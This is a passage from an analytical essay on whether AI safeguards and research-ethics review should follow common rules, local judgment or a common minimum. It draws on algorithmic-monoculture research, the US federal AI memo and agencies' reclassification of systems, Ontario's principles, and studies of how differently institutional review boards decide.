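The last argument for local judgment applies even if local people have no special knowledge and every institution is equally fallible. Computer scientists use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explain the analogy with farming, where a single disease can attack a whole crop. A common rule carries a similar risk, because an error in it reaches everyone at once.

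Suppose 100 hospitals each write their own AI rules, and each has a 10 percent chance of omitting a particular safeguard, such as a notice that no human has read a message. If they err independently, 10 will omit it on average. The number will be between 4 and 16 about 97 percent of the time, and the chance that all 100 include it is about 1 in 38,000.

Suppose instead that one central body, with the same 10 percent chance of error, writes the rule for all 100 hospitals. There is a 90 percent chance that every hospital has the safeguard and a 10 percent chance that none does. The expected number of failures is still 10, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, is 3 hospitals under local rules and 30 under the central rule.

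A patient who uses only one hospital has a 10 percent chance of missing the safeguard under either system. The difference appears when she uses two, as the woman with the tablets does:

| | Two independent rules | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals protect her | 81% | 90% |
| Only one protects her | 18% | 0% |
| Neither protects her | 1% | 10% |

Independent rules make it much less likely that she goes unprotected at both hospitals. They also create an 18 percent chance that only one hospital protects her, which is the unequal treatment that defenders of common rules object to. Which system is better for her depends on the safeguard. If a single warning about ibuprofen is enough, because she will remember it at the other hospital, independent rules protect her 99 percent of the time and a shared rule only 90 percent. A shared rule is better for privacy, since one leak is enough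 to expose her records. The chance that at least one hospital lacks a privacy safeguard is 19 percent under independent rules and 10 percent under a shared one.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) devised a measure of how far failures fall on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates. In the two-hospital example, the measure is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 1 for independent rules and 0.10 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10 for a shared rule.

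A hospital owes every patient some protection, so a single failure to provide it can wrong her. One might more plausibly hold that a single employer's arbitrary hiring rule wrongs nobody, because employers don't owe any particular applicant a job, and that the moral problem begins only when the same rule shuts a person out everywhere.

The two averages are equal only under certain assumptions. If central experts have only a 5 percent chance of omitting the safeguard, the expected number of failures falls to 5. If small hospitals make most of the local mistakes, fewer patients go unprotected than the count of hospitals suggests. How long mistakes last also matters. A central mistake that lasts one year loses patients an average of 10 hospital-years of protection, while local mistakes that last three years lose them 30. But a universal mistake might last longer, because there is no better neighboring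 hospital to expose it. The harm may also grow faster than the number of failures. If patients can escape a bad hospital only while good ones remain, failure at all 100 is more than 100 times as bad as failure at one.

### Do local institutions make different mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgment or with a shared, more accurate algorithm. Under some conditions, both firms rationally choose the algorithm, even though together they would hire better people if both used their own judgment. When they share a ranking, the second firm to hire must take the algorithm's next choice and doesn't assess the remaining candidates independently.

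This result depends on competition for candidates, so it doesn't carry over to safeguards. Eastgate can tell its patients about AI without preventing St Brendan's from doing the same. Some of the replies to critics of monoculture don't carry over either. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture does not leave more people jobless, because the number of jobs is fixed. The number of safeguards is not fixed. In this respect safeguards are more like film awards, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that every jury can choose the same actor and leave more people with nothing. They leave medicine to future work. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it too concerns a hiring market.

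Their doubts about independence are more damaging to the case for local rules. People make similar mistakes because they share a culture and sources of information, so 100 hospitals would not err independently. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two hospitals' failures would raise the standard deviation in the example from 3 to about 10. The correlation might be much higher among hospitals that buy the same product or copy the same template.

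Using different AI models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. The models studied are now old, but two hospitals that use different models to check their chatbots' answers should not assume that the models will catch different mistakes.

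Shared components do not always produce shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often, but the effects of sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how developers adapted it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work on equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions about the same individual, so variety need not mean lower quality. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much agreement is too much depends on what one assumes independent judges would do. For example, if a safeguard is hard to think of, most hospitals will miss it even if they all work independently.

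Hedden and Raghavan also show that combining separate judgments can work better than relying on one judgment or keeping many separate. In their hiring simulations, firms did worst when they shared a single noisy estimate of each candidate's quality, better when they used separate estimates, and slightly better still when they all used the average of those estimates. A central body could likewise read 100 hospitals' rules before writing its own, and it would be unlikely to miss a safeguard that 90 of them had included. But the hospitals must write their rules first. If the central rule then replaces their committees, the body will have no local rules to consult when the next problem appears.

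Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. In their model, people choose one after another between two options, and each takes the option with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, everyone who shares that record may abandon it for good. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all abandon it, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups reveal the better option more often.

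In the same way, one hospital could try a short notice about AI while its neighbor tries a long one, and both could learn which notice patients understand. But the proof assumes an observer who can see all the groups' records together. If hospitals don't test their AI locally, or keep the results to themselves, some patients get the worse notice without anyone learning from it.

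## The case for a common minimum with local additions

In the middle position, a higher body sets a common minimum of protections that every institution must provide, and institutions decide the rest. Hospitals could go on comparing short notices with long ones, as long as every hospital gave its patients some notice. Eastgate could keep its nurse and St Brendan's could keep answering in four seconds, but St Brendan's would have to tell the woman with the blood-pressure tablets that nobody had read its answer.

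The contrast between shared and independent rules suggests that a protection belongs in the common minimum if people need it nearly everywhere and a single failure is enough to harm or wrong someone, as when a hospital leaks a patient's records. Institutions are better placed to decide questions that nobody yet knows how best to answer, such as how to word a notice. Human review is hard to assign to either group. It can prevent severe harm, which is a reason to require it everywhere, but it takes staff and time, and some hospitals have much less of both.

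### Building a minimum

A required protection could be worded broadly, such as "be open about the use of AI", or specifically, such as "label every message that no clinician has read". St Brendan's might claim to satisfy the first with a page on its website, but it would have little room to interpret the second. The list of protections also needs a trigger, a test for when they apply. If the labelling rule covers only "clinical" messages, and the hospital is allowed to classify the woman's question about ibuprofen as general wellness advice, it can send her an unlabelled reply. The Common Rule already sets a binding minimum and allows additional requirements, but boards still interpret its trigger, "minimal risk", differently.

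A common minimum also needs a rule about who can grant waivers. If a hospital can excuse itself from a required protection, that protection is nearly optional, but if the hospital needs a regulator's approval, patients may suffer during the wait. One compromise is to let the hospital decide but require it to publish its reasons and renew the waiver every year.

Without outside checks, a minimum depends on each institution's goodwill. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational company whose 50-odd business units shared one AI charter. Each unit had to work out its own way of complying, and in 2024 the company was still developing central checks. The researchers found that units applied the charter differently and that accountability for risk was inconsistent. They propose shared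 standards that units implement locally with help from central advisers. Advisers would help where a minimum alone does not, such as when a small hospital wants to comply but does not know how.

The last choice is whether institutions may only add protections or may also replace required ones with others. If an add-only rule required a nurse's review, St Brendan's could not replace that review by having the chatbot decline all questions about drugs, even if that were safer. A rule that allowed substitutes would permit this, but someone would have to judge whether the substitute was good enough, and different judges might disagree. Not every addition is an improvement, either. A second reviewer might catch an error about kidneys but also delay an urgent warning by a day.

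### The US federal minimum

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set a minimum for US government agencies' use of AI in a memo called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The minimum applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used as a principal basis for decisions in any of 15 categories. The categories include medical diagnosis, facial recognition in policing, decisions about benefits, and the screening of job applicants. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing.

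Agencies must apply seven practices to high-impact AI. They must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and invite feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices or stop using the system. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and so are limited pilots that the agency's chief AI officer has certified.

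None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI. If St Brendan's were a federal hospital, it could follow all of them and still send the woman an unlabelled answer. The right to appeal would also help her less, because she might not know there was an AI decision to appeal. OMB adds that the memo creates no rights for the public.

Agencies can sometimes substitute one method for another. An agency that can't see a model's code may test the model by sending it questions, and one that already has an appeals process may extend it to AI.

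The chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it each year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver by April 3, 2026. These are sensible limits, but OMB also expects the same officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which gives the officer some incentive to grant waivers.

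Central control of exceptions would not necessarily be stricter. Under the previous administration's version of the minimum, OMB itself granted one-year extensions for 206 uses of AI, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that agencies had identified only 227 uses in the consolidated inventory at that point as affecting rights or safety.

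### Waivers and reclassification

Agencies have rarely used waivers. After the April 2026 deadline, the government technology news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and examined their public inventories of AI uses. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Department of Energy as "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use. That waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but the tool did not need the waiver because Energy had classified it as not high-impact. There seems to be no public count of waivers across the whole government.

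This doesn't necessarily mean that agencies are following the practices, because they can avoid them more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact. That decision removes all seven practices with no yearly renewal, whereas a waiver lifts one or more and the officer must renew it every year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but determined were not.

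Agencies also differ greatly in how much of their AI they place in the category. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tabulates OMB's figures for 2025:

| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Agriculture | 162 | 4 | 2% |
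| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

Much of this variation may reflect differences in how agencies use AI. Veterans Affairs uses it to help review colonoscopies and breast exams, while NASA says that most of its systems are still in research. The figure for HHS, the health department, is harder to explain. One of its systems extracts information about parents whose children were separated from them at the border. HHS listed it as "safety-impacting" in 2024, but a year later determined that it was not high-impact because it only pulls out key facts and its outputs aren't a principal basis for any decision. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* quotes policy analyst Quinn Anex-Ries, who objects that the published justification is two sentences long. HHS may be right about the system, but outsiders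 can't judge that from two sentences.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found that 85 percent of those in the old risk categories kept an equivalent label after reclassification. Agencies downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

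The deadline did change some agencies' behavior. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency instead removed the high-impact label from a records system, and Energy removed it from two Microsoft assistants. These may be reasonable decisions about office software, though the timing is suspicious.

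The stakes were higher at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes Mobile Fortify, an app with which immigration agents check people's faces and fingerprints against government records. Agents had used it since May 2025, but by January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had still not completed an impact assessment or set up an appeal process for it. DHS updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that, among other changes, Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a traveler identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its earlier account of the safeguards. ICE relabelled a license-plate reader as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September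 2025.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even where the field is blank, but a person subject to the system can't find out. Some agencies later filled in the missing information.

### Interpreting "principal basis"

Most of these disputes are about the words "principal basis" in the trigger. AI often supplies part of the information a person acts on, and it can be very hard to say when that part becomes a principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier federal policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That trigger would cover many more systems, including some harmless ones, so agencies would need lighter duties for low-risk uses.

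A central body can also narrow the minimum by interpreting it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, advised departments that most AI used in hiring is not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. Departments could therefore use AI to assess and recommend applicants without following any of the seven practices. In January, ICE had classified a résumé-scoring tool as high-impact.

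OPM's guidance may well make agencies more consistent, but it would do so by giving applicants less protection. Its reasoning also depends on officials reviewing independently, but doctors who used AI drafts seem to have adopted some of the model's assessments. If the same reasoning applied to hospitals, Eastgate's chatbot would arguably not be a principal basis for anything, because a nurse reads every medical answer. Eastgate could then skip the testing that would tell the nurse which mistakes to look for.

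### Ontario's two sets of principles

In the Canadian province of Ontario, a December 2024 AI directive sets binding requirements for provincial ministries. In January 2026, the province's privacy and human rights regulators published more specific principles as non-binding guidance for organizations that use AI. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive* (2026) compares the two.

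The directive's transparency principle is that the public should be told how a service uses AI, in a way that helps people understand the outcomes. St Brendan's web page might meet that principle. The regulators' principles require institutions to tell people when they are interacting with AI and when AI has generated the information they are seeing. The regulators also want institutions to verify a system's performance independently of the vendor's assurances, and to let people choose a human decision-maker instead of a high-risk automated decision.

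The woman would be better off under Ontario's principles than under the US memo, but only if the institution followed them. Ignoring them is risky, because the regulators also oversee binding privacy and human rights law. Still, the principles set a higher standard than the memo but are less enforceable. Neither text is evidence of how well institutions protect residents in practice.

The regulators also warn that an AI system that treats diverse groups identically may discriminate against some of them. A common minimum can have the same effect. A rule requiring both hospitals to display the same English sentence would protect Eastgate's patients poorly if many of them cannot read English.

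### When a precise rule fits badly

Vague rules can be replaced with precise ones, but some institutions can't meet the demands that precise rules can make. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Such a department would struggle to follow a rule that a person must approve every output. The federal minimum is more flexible because it requires only oversight "suitable" to the use and allows waivers.

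The case for granting a waiver because of a staff shortage is less clear. A farmer who applies for a loan needs a fair decision just as much after staff cuts as before them. If a government could avoid its duty to protect people by dismissing the staff who did that work, the minimum would offer little protection. The department could instead use AI for fewer consequential decisions, or accept slower decisions.

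A better approach may be to specify the result and leave the method open. The rule might require that patients learn, in a language they understand, whether a person has read the answer. Eastgate could use four translations and St Brendan's a spoken message. This rule would be harder to check, because an inspector can see a label in seconds but has to question patients to find out whether they understood it.

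### When the minimum becomes the maximum

OMB calls its practices an "initial baseline" and encourages agencies to develop their own. In the same memo, it tells them to keep their policies to "the minimum number of requirements necessary" for trustworthy AI. An official proposing an additional safeguard and a superior rejecting it could therefore both cite the memo.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) illustrates how local additions can erode. In December 2024, DHS (2024) announced that it was exceeding government-wide standards on transparency, accountability and responsible use. Its revised AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center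 for Democracy & Technology: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so in principle the officer can waive the department's own additions but not the federal minimum. The policy also used to require the chief privacy officer to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now requires only that AI "complies" with them.

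The minimum may not have caused any of this, because the administration changed in between and the new one wanted faster adoption of AI. Other agencies still do more than the minimum requires. NASA says that all its AI uses completed an impact assessment, though only one is high-impact, and the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

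### Remaining objections from both sides

People who favor common rules would say that a minimum gives everyone enough protection at best, not equal protection. The woman would learn that nobody at St Brendan's had read her answer, but she would still get a nurse at only one of the two hospitals. A defender of the minimum can reply that differences matter much less once everyone is reasonably safe. That is convincing if the local additions are conveniences, such as a friendlier notice, but not if an unreviewed answer could damage her kidneys, because then the minimum is too low.

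They would also object that agencies decide for themselves whether the federal minimum applies. The middle position can accommodate this objection by giving an outside body the power to classify systems and publish its reasons. This would cause delays, and the body would need to know a good deal about how each agency uses its AI.

Defenders of local judgment would ask who chose the minimum. Requiring notice everywhere but leaving human review optional gives openness priority over safety in some cases, and a committee like Harrow's might reasonably prefer the reverse. A tribe might object even to a minimum that its own rules exceed, because accepting it would mean accepting an outsider's authority over research on its members. An exemption for tribal governments would meet that objection, but an exemption for a hospital that merely dislikes the rule would be much harder to justify.

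The argument from shared error also still applies in part. The federal list leaves out notice, so every agency that adds nothing to the list will leave it out too. Local additions can correct this, but only where someone sees the omission and has permission to fix it.

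## What happens when many ethics boards review one study

The choice between common rules, local judgment and a common minimum matters to patients only if local reviewers protect them differently. Patients would notice differences in whether anyone asked for their consent, whether they could join a study, and what researchers did with their bodies or records. But boards might differ mainly in the paperwork they require, such as making a researcher submit the consent form four times. Common rules would then save researchers a lot of time without doing much for patients.

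### Sixteen boards and one lung-injury trial

A trial for patients with acute lung injury compared two ways of setting a ventilator, one with the traditional volume of air in each breath and one with less. Silverman, Hull and Sugarman (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, surveyed the 16 American boards that had reviewed the trial's shared protocol, and collected the consent form each board had approved.

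One board waived consent, five let researchers obtain it by telephone, and three allowed prisoners to enrol. Only three of the 16 consent forms contained every basic element that federal regulations require, such as the foreseeable risks, the alternatives to taking part and the right to refuse. Of the other 13, six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The reading level needed to understand the forms ranged from eighth grade to some college.

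The waiver would plainly matter to patients or their families, since it let one hospital enroll patients without asking for consent, which the other 15 required. Telephone consent is harder to classify. People on ventilators usually can't speak for themselves, so the decision often falls to a relative, who may live far away. A board that forbids telephone consent may be insisting on a proper conversation, or it may be excluding that relative from the decision.

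Some boards kept prisoners out of the trial, presumably to protect people who are easy to pressure. But the ARDS Network, which ran the trial, reported in 2000 that about 31 percent of patients who received the smaller breaths died, compared with about 40 percent of the others. The stricter rule may therefore have left some prisoners less safe, because it denied them an even chance of the better treatment, although no board could have known this when it voted.

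The 25 omissions look serious, though a doctor may have explained aloud what a form left out. The survey covers only what boards approved, so patients' experiences could have varied more or less than the forms did.

### Who has to ask, and whom

Other studies also found that boards disagree about waivers. In PARITY, an international pediatric study, 44 of 60 boards would waive consent and 16 would not, according to *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval*. Those boards work in different countries, so national law may explain some of the split. *Navigating the institutional review board approval process* (2014) lists boards' differing interpretations of the waiver rules as a major barrier to approval of an observational study of critical care.

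Boards also differ on whether researchers must seek a child's own agreement, which research ethics calls assent. McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues, in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, asked 42 cystic fibrosis centers how their boards had handled a single genetic study, and 31 replied. Ten of the 31 boards did not require researchers to seek a child's assent. A ten-year-old could therefore have a say about joining at one hospital, while at another only a parent would decide. The two hospitals would be treating the children differently, even if the same things happened to both children afterwards.

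Each board in that study also required between one and four consent documents, and 15 required at least two. Most of that burden falls on the researcher, but a family might benefit from a second form if it lets them join the study but refuse to have a sample stored.

Surveys suggest that such differences go beyond one disease. *Institutional review board practices regarding assent in pediatric research* reports that 58 percent of boards would let researchers enrol a child who can't give assent in a study that wouldn't benefit the child, even if children who can give assent were available. Boards largely followed the regulations for adults where those offered a model, but otherwise their practices varied widely.

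Some ethics boards differ only over how consent is documented. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* describes a trial of online teaching modules at seven medical schools. The modules already had a consent page, but one board also required a written form, so its students gave the same consent twice. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) reports that in a study of quality improvement at 14 hospitals, 11 sites required documented consent. The other sites may have required consent without a signature, or they may not have required consent at all.

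### Exempt, expedited or full review

Boards also differ in whether they exempt a study, give it an expedited review by one member, or take it to a full meeting. Four studies show how far boards can split on the same protocol:

| Study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care for diabetes and high blood pressure, 43 veterans' clinics | 1 | 10 | 31 |
| Genetics of cystic fibrosis, 31 centers | 0 | 7 | 24 |
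| Online modules for medical students, 7 schools | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Quality improvement, 14 hospitals | 0 | 12 | 2 |

The veterans' study comes from Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. It only observed how well care followed medical guidelines, and the researchers designed it to qualify for expedited review. The remaining clinic, the 43rd, refused it as too risky. Getting the study through the boards took about 4,680 hours of staff time, or roughly 109 per clinic.

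Most of those hours made no difference that a participant would notice. Twenty-three boards required consent form sections that did not apply to the study, and most resubmissions were for wording changes. But 12 boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. In a study that only collects information, the main risk is often a loss of privacy, and even a signed consent form can add to that risk by putting the participant's name on file.

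The level of review matters to participants only if a full meeting catches dangers that a single reviewer would miss, which is plausible but can't be determined from the counts in the table. A refusal affects people at that site directly, because it decides whether they can take part. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes another project that one board refused because of risk, while another board gave it expedited approval. The researcher, Petersen, saw no good justification for such a wide gap.

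In a study of treatment for substance abuse, the boards of all eight participating medical centers held their own full reviews after the researchers' home board had approved it. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* reports that the extra reviews cost $56,191, or 16.8 percent of the research grant for the period. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* adds that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for conflicting revisions, so a researcher could not satisfy them all with one document. The same paper found too little evidence to estimate the overall burden of ethics review, but judged that repeated local review of multi-site research was likely to be burdensome.

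### How risky is an allergy test?

A board's estimate of risk can determine whether a study happens. When a study offers a child no direct benefit, federal rules let a board approve it only if the risk is minimal or a "minor increase" over minimal. In *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) asked 188 board chairs by telephone to rate the risk of common procedures for healthy 11-year-olds.

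For an allergy skin test, 23 percent chose minimal risk, 43 percent a minor increase and 27 percent more than a minor increase. (The rest didn't know.) The gap between the first two answers matters less than the gap between the second and the third, because chairs who gave the third answer would have to turn the study down. The survey's figures can be turned into a rough measure of disagreement. Pick two chairs at random from those who gave a rating, and ask how often one could approve the procedure and the other could not:

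| Procedure | Could approve | Could not approve | Two chairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single blood draw | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 83% | 9% | 18% |
| Confidential survey on sexual activity | 73% | 19% | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 66% | 27% | 42% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 37% | 59% | 48% |

On the drug study, two chairs picked at random would disagree almost half the time, barely better than if each had tossed a coin, even though they had been told the exact risk of death. Shah and colleagues compare that risk with the risk to a child on a car trip across town in rush hour. The two risks are about the same, and such trips are surely part of daily life. The chairs almost always agreed about the blood draw.

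If boards vote as their chairs answered, a child at one hospital could undergo a skin test for research that a child elsewhere could not. That assumption is very uncertain, because the cases were hypothetical, each chair answered alone, and a real board can question the researcher or change its view through discussion. Shah and colleagues also stress that their figures don't show which chairs were mistaken. A strict chair might be protecting children from needless anxiety about needles or blocking harmless research that children need.

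### Studies that every board approved

The best evidence that boards differ mainly over paperwork comes from an asthma trial. Stair, Reed and colleagues (2001), in *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol*, followed one protocol through 44 boards in 17 American states. The boards approved eight applications with little or no change, but asked for an average of 3.5 changes per site. They asked for changes to the consent form at 91 percent of sites, to the study's logistics and supervision at 45 percent, and to the research process at 43 percent.

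All 44 boards then approved the same basic protocol, including the rules on who could join, the treatment and the data researchers would collect. A patient with an asthma attack would therefore have been offered essentially the same study at any of the 44 hospitals, though she might have read a different form first. The boards in the Parkinson's disease trial had followed the same pattern.

Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, report even closer agreement on two studies that might have been expected to draw objections. One protocol screened children for Fabry disease, an inherited disorder, and used genetic tests for the girls. The other tested a device for removing clots from the brains of stroke patients, who may be unable to give informed consent. The researchers submitted the protocols to 34 boards in Germany and one in Austria. No board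 objected to either protocol, though one never issued a decision on the stroke study because the researchers had put it on hold.

Fifteen of the 35 boards wanted changes to the consent documents. Only four proposed changes to the protocol, and none of these led to an amendment. Of the 65 changes to consent documents, 25 concerned language or layout, 23 concerned data protection, the storage of samples or how researchers would obtain consent, and 17 concerned the study's content or risks. So more than half of the requests were about subjects that matter to patients. Rewording a paragraph about data protection may help a parent decide whether to consent, but it doesn't necessarily protect the data better.

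This near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks, because the boards did not judge independently. The researchers went first to the board at each study's coordinating center, which asked for 19 changes to one study and 15 to the other. They then approached the other boards with a corrected protocol and a favorable decision. Four boards simply accepted the earlier decision. The agreement may mean that the first board did its job well, or that later boards were reluctant to contradict it.

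Edwards defended committees' freedom to differ in 2004. *Differences between Research Ethics Committees* (2007), which Edwards wrote with Stone and Swift, found 26 articles on the subject, of which only five reported that some committees approved what others rejected. This is a problem for critics who describe local review as a lottery. If committees seldom disagree about whether to approve a study, most of the variation in the literature must concern how the study is carried out.

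However, much of how a study is run would affect participants. Every board approved the lung-injury trial, but one did not require participants' consent. A count of approvals and rejections would not show this difference.

Such counts also tend to miss the boards that say no. Silverman, Hull and Sugarman surveyed only hospitals that were taking part in the trial, so a board that had refused could not have appeared in their sample. PARITY shows how much this can matter, because its researchers also collected answers from sites that never joined. Among participating sites, 82 percent of boards allowed a waiver of consent, compared with 47 percent among the others. Anyone who looked only at the participants would have thought the boards agreed more than they did. (The missing sites may have dropped out for other reasons too. Their boards were also about twice as likely to require a legal review.)

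### Refusals under the same national rules

A European study of genes and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did record refusals. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (Tridente, Holloway and colleagues, 2019) describes how ethics boards in 18 countries reviewed the same protocol. The researchers wanted a single set of blood samples from intensive care patients, many of whom could not consent for themselves.

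In 14 countries, every participating unit got approval. Local committees split in three countries, even though those within each country followed the same national rules. They approved the study for 12 of 15 units in Germany, 14 of 22 in Italy and 5 of 9 in Israel, so 15 of these 46 units could not take part. In Italy, committees objected to genetic research on people who lacked capacity and to taking blood from an unconscious patient. In Israel, they worried about sending samples abroad. Portugal's national committee and one local committee rejected the study, mainly because they feared the data would be used commercially, and no Portuguese unit took part.

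Patients, or at least their families, would feel these differences. An unconscious patient in one Italian hospital might have her blood taken and her DNA stored in a research collection, while another hospital's committee ruled this out. The medical stakes were small for both patients, since the only physical burden was a blood sample and the study offered no direct benefit, but the hospitals differed in how far they protected someone who could not speak for herself.

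Together, the studies suggest that boards rarely change the treatment participants are offered. They differ much more often over consent and assent, and occasionally over whether people can take part at all. The largest and best-documented differences are in forms, delays and levels of review, which mostly affect researchers. Critics are right that similar participants get different protection, but far fewer of the differences affect participants than a full list of the boards' disagreements would suggest.

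### Measuring protection directly

Even the differences in consent don't show which participants were better protected. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, examined 43 studies and found none that measured whether review protects participants. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that further work on consistency, staffing or review times won't show whether it does unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights.

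The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* points out that it is easier to document a harm that occurred than to show that a board prevented one, which helps explain the neglect. In a presentation that HHS summarizes, a speaker named Taylor said that we do not yet know how to judge boards' effectiveness or compare their performance.

Recent work still relies on opinion. Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, surveyed 106 researchers and 136 committee members in India, where each site's committee normally reviews a trial separately. About half of the members and a slightly smaller share of the researchers rated committees "very effective". But members have a reason to think well of their own work, and only about 12 percent of the people who received a direct invitation replied. More tellingly, 70 percent of members and 72 percent of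 researchers reported no communication with the committees at a trial's other sites, so a committee that learns of a danger may not tell the others.

A better study would follow participants. If two boards approved different consent forms for the same trial, researchers could randomly assign the forms to patients within each hospital, then ask the patients a week later what they had agreed to and whether they knew they could leave the trial. If 60 percent understood under one form and 70 percent under the other, a study with about 350 patients per form would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent threshold. Similar results for both forms would suggest that the choice between them made little difference to what patients understood.

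Injuries are harder to study because they are rarer. To detect a fall in serious injuries from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with the same confidence, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group. They would need more if they compared whole hospitals, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. The sepsis study, with 160 intensive care units, recruited 2,257 patients in total.

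Neither design would show whether a refusal was right. To test that, researchers could send many boards a protocol with a known danger in it, as GAO did on a smaller scale with its invented surgical product. A board that missed the danger would have made a mistake, which a reasonable difference in values could not explain. Researchers would also need to send some harmless protocols, because otherwise a board that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

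Hospitals could test chatbots in much the same way, and far more cheaply. They could give the chatbots at Eastgate and St Brendan's the same hundred invented questions, some with a hidden danger, such as ibuprofen for a patient with weak kidneys. Counting the warnings that reach the patient would show more about how well patients are protected than comparing the hospitals' policies.

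## Whether boards disagree because of local conditions or by chance

When 16 American boards reviewed the ventilator trial, each reviewed it only for its own hospital. The board that waived consent may have had a reason specific to its patients. Its members may also have been unusually lenient, or its strictest member may have been absent that day. We can't tell which from the 16 decisions, because no two boards considered the same patients.

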